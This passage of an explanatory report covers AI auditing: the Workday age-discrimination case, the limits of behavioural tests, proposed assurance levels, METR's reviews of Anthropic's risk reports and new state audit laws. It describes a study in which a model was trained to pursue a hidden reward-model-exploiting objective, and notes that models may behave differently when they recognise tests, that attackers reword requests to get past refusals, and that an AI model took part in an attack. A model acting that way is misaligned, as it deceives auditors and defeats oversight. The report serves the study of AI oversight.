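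The judge then refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California law. On 6 July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminate. Workday can ask the court to reconsider the group claim once both sides have exchanged evidence, according to Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*.

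A governance certificate wouldn't settle the case, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines how a vendor manages AI risks, not who gets interviews. For the same reason, a verdict against a certified vendor wouldn't prove that the certifier had made a mistake. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 would be more relevant, but those audits compare applicants by sex and race, not age.

Under federal age discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people by showing that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age. Records of why the developers chose each feature and how they tested for unequal results could support or undermine that defence.

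The plaintiffs will need evidence about decisions, and adding up all the rejections could mislead a court. Imagine two employers that use the same software. The first interviews 20 per cent of applicants from each age group, and the second interviews 5 per cent:

| | Under 40: applied | Under 40: interviewed | 40 and over: applied | 40 and over: interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
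| Second employer | 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Both together | 1,200 | 210 (17.5%) | 1,200 | 90 (7.5%) |

The combined impact ratio is 0.43, although neither employer favours younger people. The gap appears because most older applicants applied to the employer with fewer places. Combining the figures can also hide real discrimination. An expert would therefore need to compare applicants for similar jobs at the same employer, and to have each employer's settings to know what the software did with those applicants.

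## Combined audits at frontier AI companies

Employers use Workday's software to screen applicants, so an expert can count who got an interview. A frontier AI company, which develops the most capable general-purpose models, has no comparable record of decisions to give auditors. The benefits office might rent one of its models to summarise claimants' letters, while other customers use the same model to write software or ask about a rash. Auditors therefore rely mostly on behavioural tests, in which someone invents tasks and records what the model does.

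### Tests in place of decisions

A test of behaviour resembles a decision audit because its conclusion is about outputs. But the sample includes only tasks the testers thought of, and the people who cause the most harm may think of others. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 differently worded requests for help building a weapon, and the model refuses them all. By the rare-failure formula, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of that kind.

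That would be an excellent result for a benefits model, but someone who wants the weapon can keep rewording the request. If the model complies once in 10,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 10,000 attempts produce at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A real attacker would also learn from each refusal, so the true chance is probably higher.

An auditor could sample real conversations from the company's logs instead. But whether an answer was right often depends on what the user wanted, and the logs may not include harms that nobody has attempted yet. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

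The nearest equivalent of a case review is an investigation of one incident. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, investigated an attack in which an OpenAI model took part. The target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

### The company as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose examining the whole company, because the risk comes from its software, computing hardware and governance together. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in a test, while the company guards the model's weights so badly that a thief could copy them and train the refusals away. Staff might also use a more capable, unreleased model, which an audit of the company's public products would miss.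 The misread rent figures at the benefits office were a small example of the same error.

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its policies, the law and good industry practice. They might need to interview staff and see a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a company could show some material only to a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise it. Auditors would also have to check that any such summary left out nothing important.

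How much an audit can establish depends on this access, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
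| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted, across all relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to check for deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so a dangerous company could receive a damning report at AAL-2 while a safe one receives a favourable but weak report at AAL-1. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for combining the two kinds of audit, because at AAL-2 auditors look well beyond one system to how the company runs. Nobody can yet perform an AAL-4 audit, so every favourable conclusion about a frontier company depends partly on the company's honesty.

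The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess models for developers and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but people with less to gain from the proposal still need to test the levels.

### Model, system and governance levels

A company can also employ its own auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team that reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. They compare three levels at which it could work, and a combination of them:

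| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast the assurance degrades | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful outputs | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and protection of the weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, who can stop a release, and how staff raise concerns | Slowly | Low | Low |
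| All three | The links between technical risks and the people responsible for them | Slowly | High | Medium |

Work at the model level is closest to a decision audit, although it includes checking the company's own tests. Work at the other two levels is process auditing.

Gomez and colleagues think model-level audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities. But the results can go out of date quickly, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards and companies keep releasing new models. The paper cites an average of about 110 days between major releases, so an auditor who tested one model a year would miss roughly two releases in three. Rules about who may stop a release can last for years, so an audit of those rules can stay current for longer.

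These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. By these ratings, the governance audit is the cheapest, stays valid longest and interferes least with releases, so a company would be most tempted to buy it, even though it reveals the least about what a model does.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that companies had obtained assurance about governance. Most of the existing assurance consisted of security certificates and outside tests of particular capabilities. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, but the code doesn't specify who does the work. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal chief auditor could lead a mixed team, keeping the most sensitive material inside the company and bringing in outside specialists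 for the rest.

### Finding a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much evidence about how a model was built adds to tests of its behaviour. They trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then had four teams investigate the model without being told the objective.

Developers often train a language model using a second model, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

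Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features a person can often interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. The training data also contained documents describing the errors the model exploited, which might not be true for an objective that arose by accident. The result is still informative, because the successful teams used evidence that the fourth could not see. Auditors who are given only the access a company's customers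 have work under the same conditions as the fourth team.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks its models pose and has had METR review parts of those reports. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

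The misalignment section rests on eight main claims, which draw on evidence about both how the models behave and how they were built. One claim, about behaviour, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Part of another, about process, is that their training methods are somewhat unlikely to have produced a severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. A third is that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

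Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because the safeguards or alignment training were convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

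The reason for the verdict matters because an argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each stronger model, whatever the company does about safety. One based on good safeguards might still apply to the next model, but METR did not think Anthropic had established such an argument.

This was a fairly light review of claims. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication, but it made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. Even with this limited access, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

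METR's access then improved. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

For its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for AI systems automating research. But it thought the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so they don't show that better access led to the sharper disagreement. Still, METR could hardly have judged the pace of Anthropic's research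 without internal data.

Better access also left outsiders with less evidence to check, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose only whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR's accompanying assessment of research at Anthropic, also from November 2026, reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

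### What the new rules require

In 2026 three US states passed laws on auditing AI, and six companies agreed with the White House to hire auditors. Only one of the state measures requires a company to have an audit:

| Measure | Must a company have an audit? | What the audit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Process |
| California SB 813 | No | Process, with some attention to behaviour when the state approves auditors |
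| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Process |
| Virginia HB 797 | No, it only orders a study | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Not specified |

Illinois was the third state to regulate the safety practices of large AI developers, after California and New York, and went further by requiring outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these audits of companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

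The auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied with these duties and describe any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to test a model. A separate clause bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor might want to test a model to check such a statement. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor might only need to find out what the company knew at the time.

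This is a process audit, and the company sets much of the criterion it is audited against, because it decides which thresholds go into its framework. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

California's laws govern auditors instead. SB 813, whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set out how an auditor can be designated an "independent verification organization". It defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. But when designating auditors, the agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of a system in operation, which seems to require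 some skill in testing behaviour.

Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations, but they might choose to because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. According to California State Assembly analysts, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write standards for AI systems, including advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

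AB 1405 uses the same definition of an audit. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must disclose what they did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. These disclosures would help readers spot abstraction errors, but the law requires auditors to give the report only to the company.

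Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asks the commission to evaluate whether a framework for third-party auditors is feasible, and to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these bills, overstates the act by describing it as an instruction to recommend a licensing law.

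The White House accord has the nearest deadline and the least detail. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December. The published commitments, as Stan lists them, don't specify what the auditors should examine or when they should finish, so a company could meet the auditing commitment by signing a contract for a narrow review of paperwork.

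### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. California's SB 813 likewise lets designated organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess.

These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still want to be hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from one company and hopes to keep the work for five years. After the first audit, $8 million in future fees depends on the company's goodwill, even though no payment depends on what an audit finds.

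Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move from AI companies to auditors or the reverse. California adopted a cooling-off period only for moves from companies to auditors. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company within the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one while they are working on it.

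Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

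Gyges wrote in September, before METR's two critical reviews appeared. The reviews are some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but they don't resolve the point about authority, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it.

Payment can also take forms other than fees. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident using about $400,000 of free credits that OpenAI provided for its models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used came from the same family as the one involved in the attack. An investigator without a large budget might have had no better option, but a model might be poor at detecting faults it shares with another model in its family.

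Paying auditors from a common fund, or having a public body appoint them, would make them less dependent on the company they audit. Neither would solve the problem that Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers more basic. Companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Even a perfectly independent auditor would therefore have to rely on opinion. This problem is a good reason to publish more of the underlying evidence, but it applies less to process questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework.

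An audit could do harm if a company used it mainly as a defence. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed schemes could protect AI companies more than people.

### Whether companies act on findings

Most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic, and it shows changes to documents more clearly than changes to models. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had received the second version on 3 March, about three weeks after the first, and expected the public report to follow it.

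In May, METR (2026) similarly published a review of a section on automated research, followed by an updated version that took expected revisions into account. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

After METR's November review, Anthropic changed its position on a related question. In an amended filing dated 10 November 2026 for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests the review may have contributed, but a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to be careful about what it discloses.

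Incidents may prompt larger changes than reviews do. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after models repeatedly misbehaved. An auditor would hope to prompt the same response before harm occurs.

Anthropic volunteered for METR's reviews, so its conduct is a poor guide to how a reluctant company would behave. The Illinois audits should provide better evidence. Auditors must explain any material deviations they find and include any recommendations for improvement. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit clause doesn't require the company to adopt the recommendations, but because the audits are annual, outsiders will be able to check whether a deviation recurs the following year, unless the company has redacted it.
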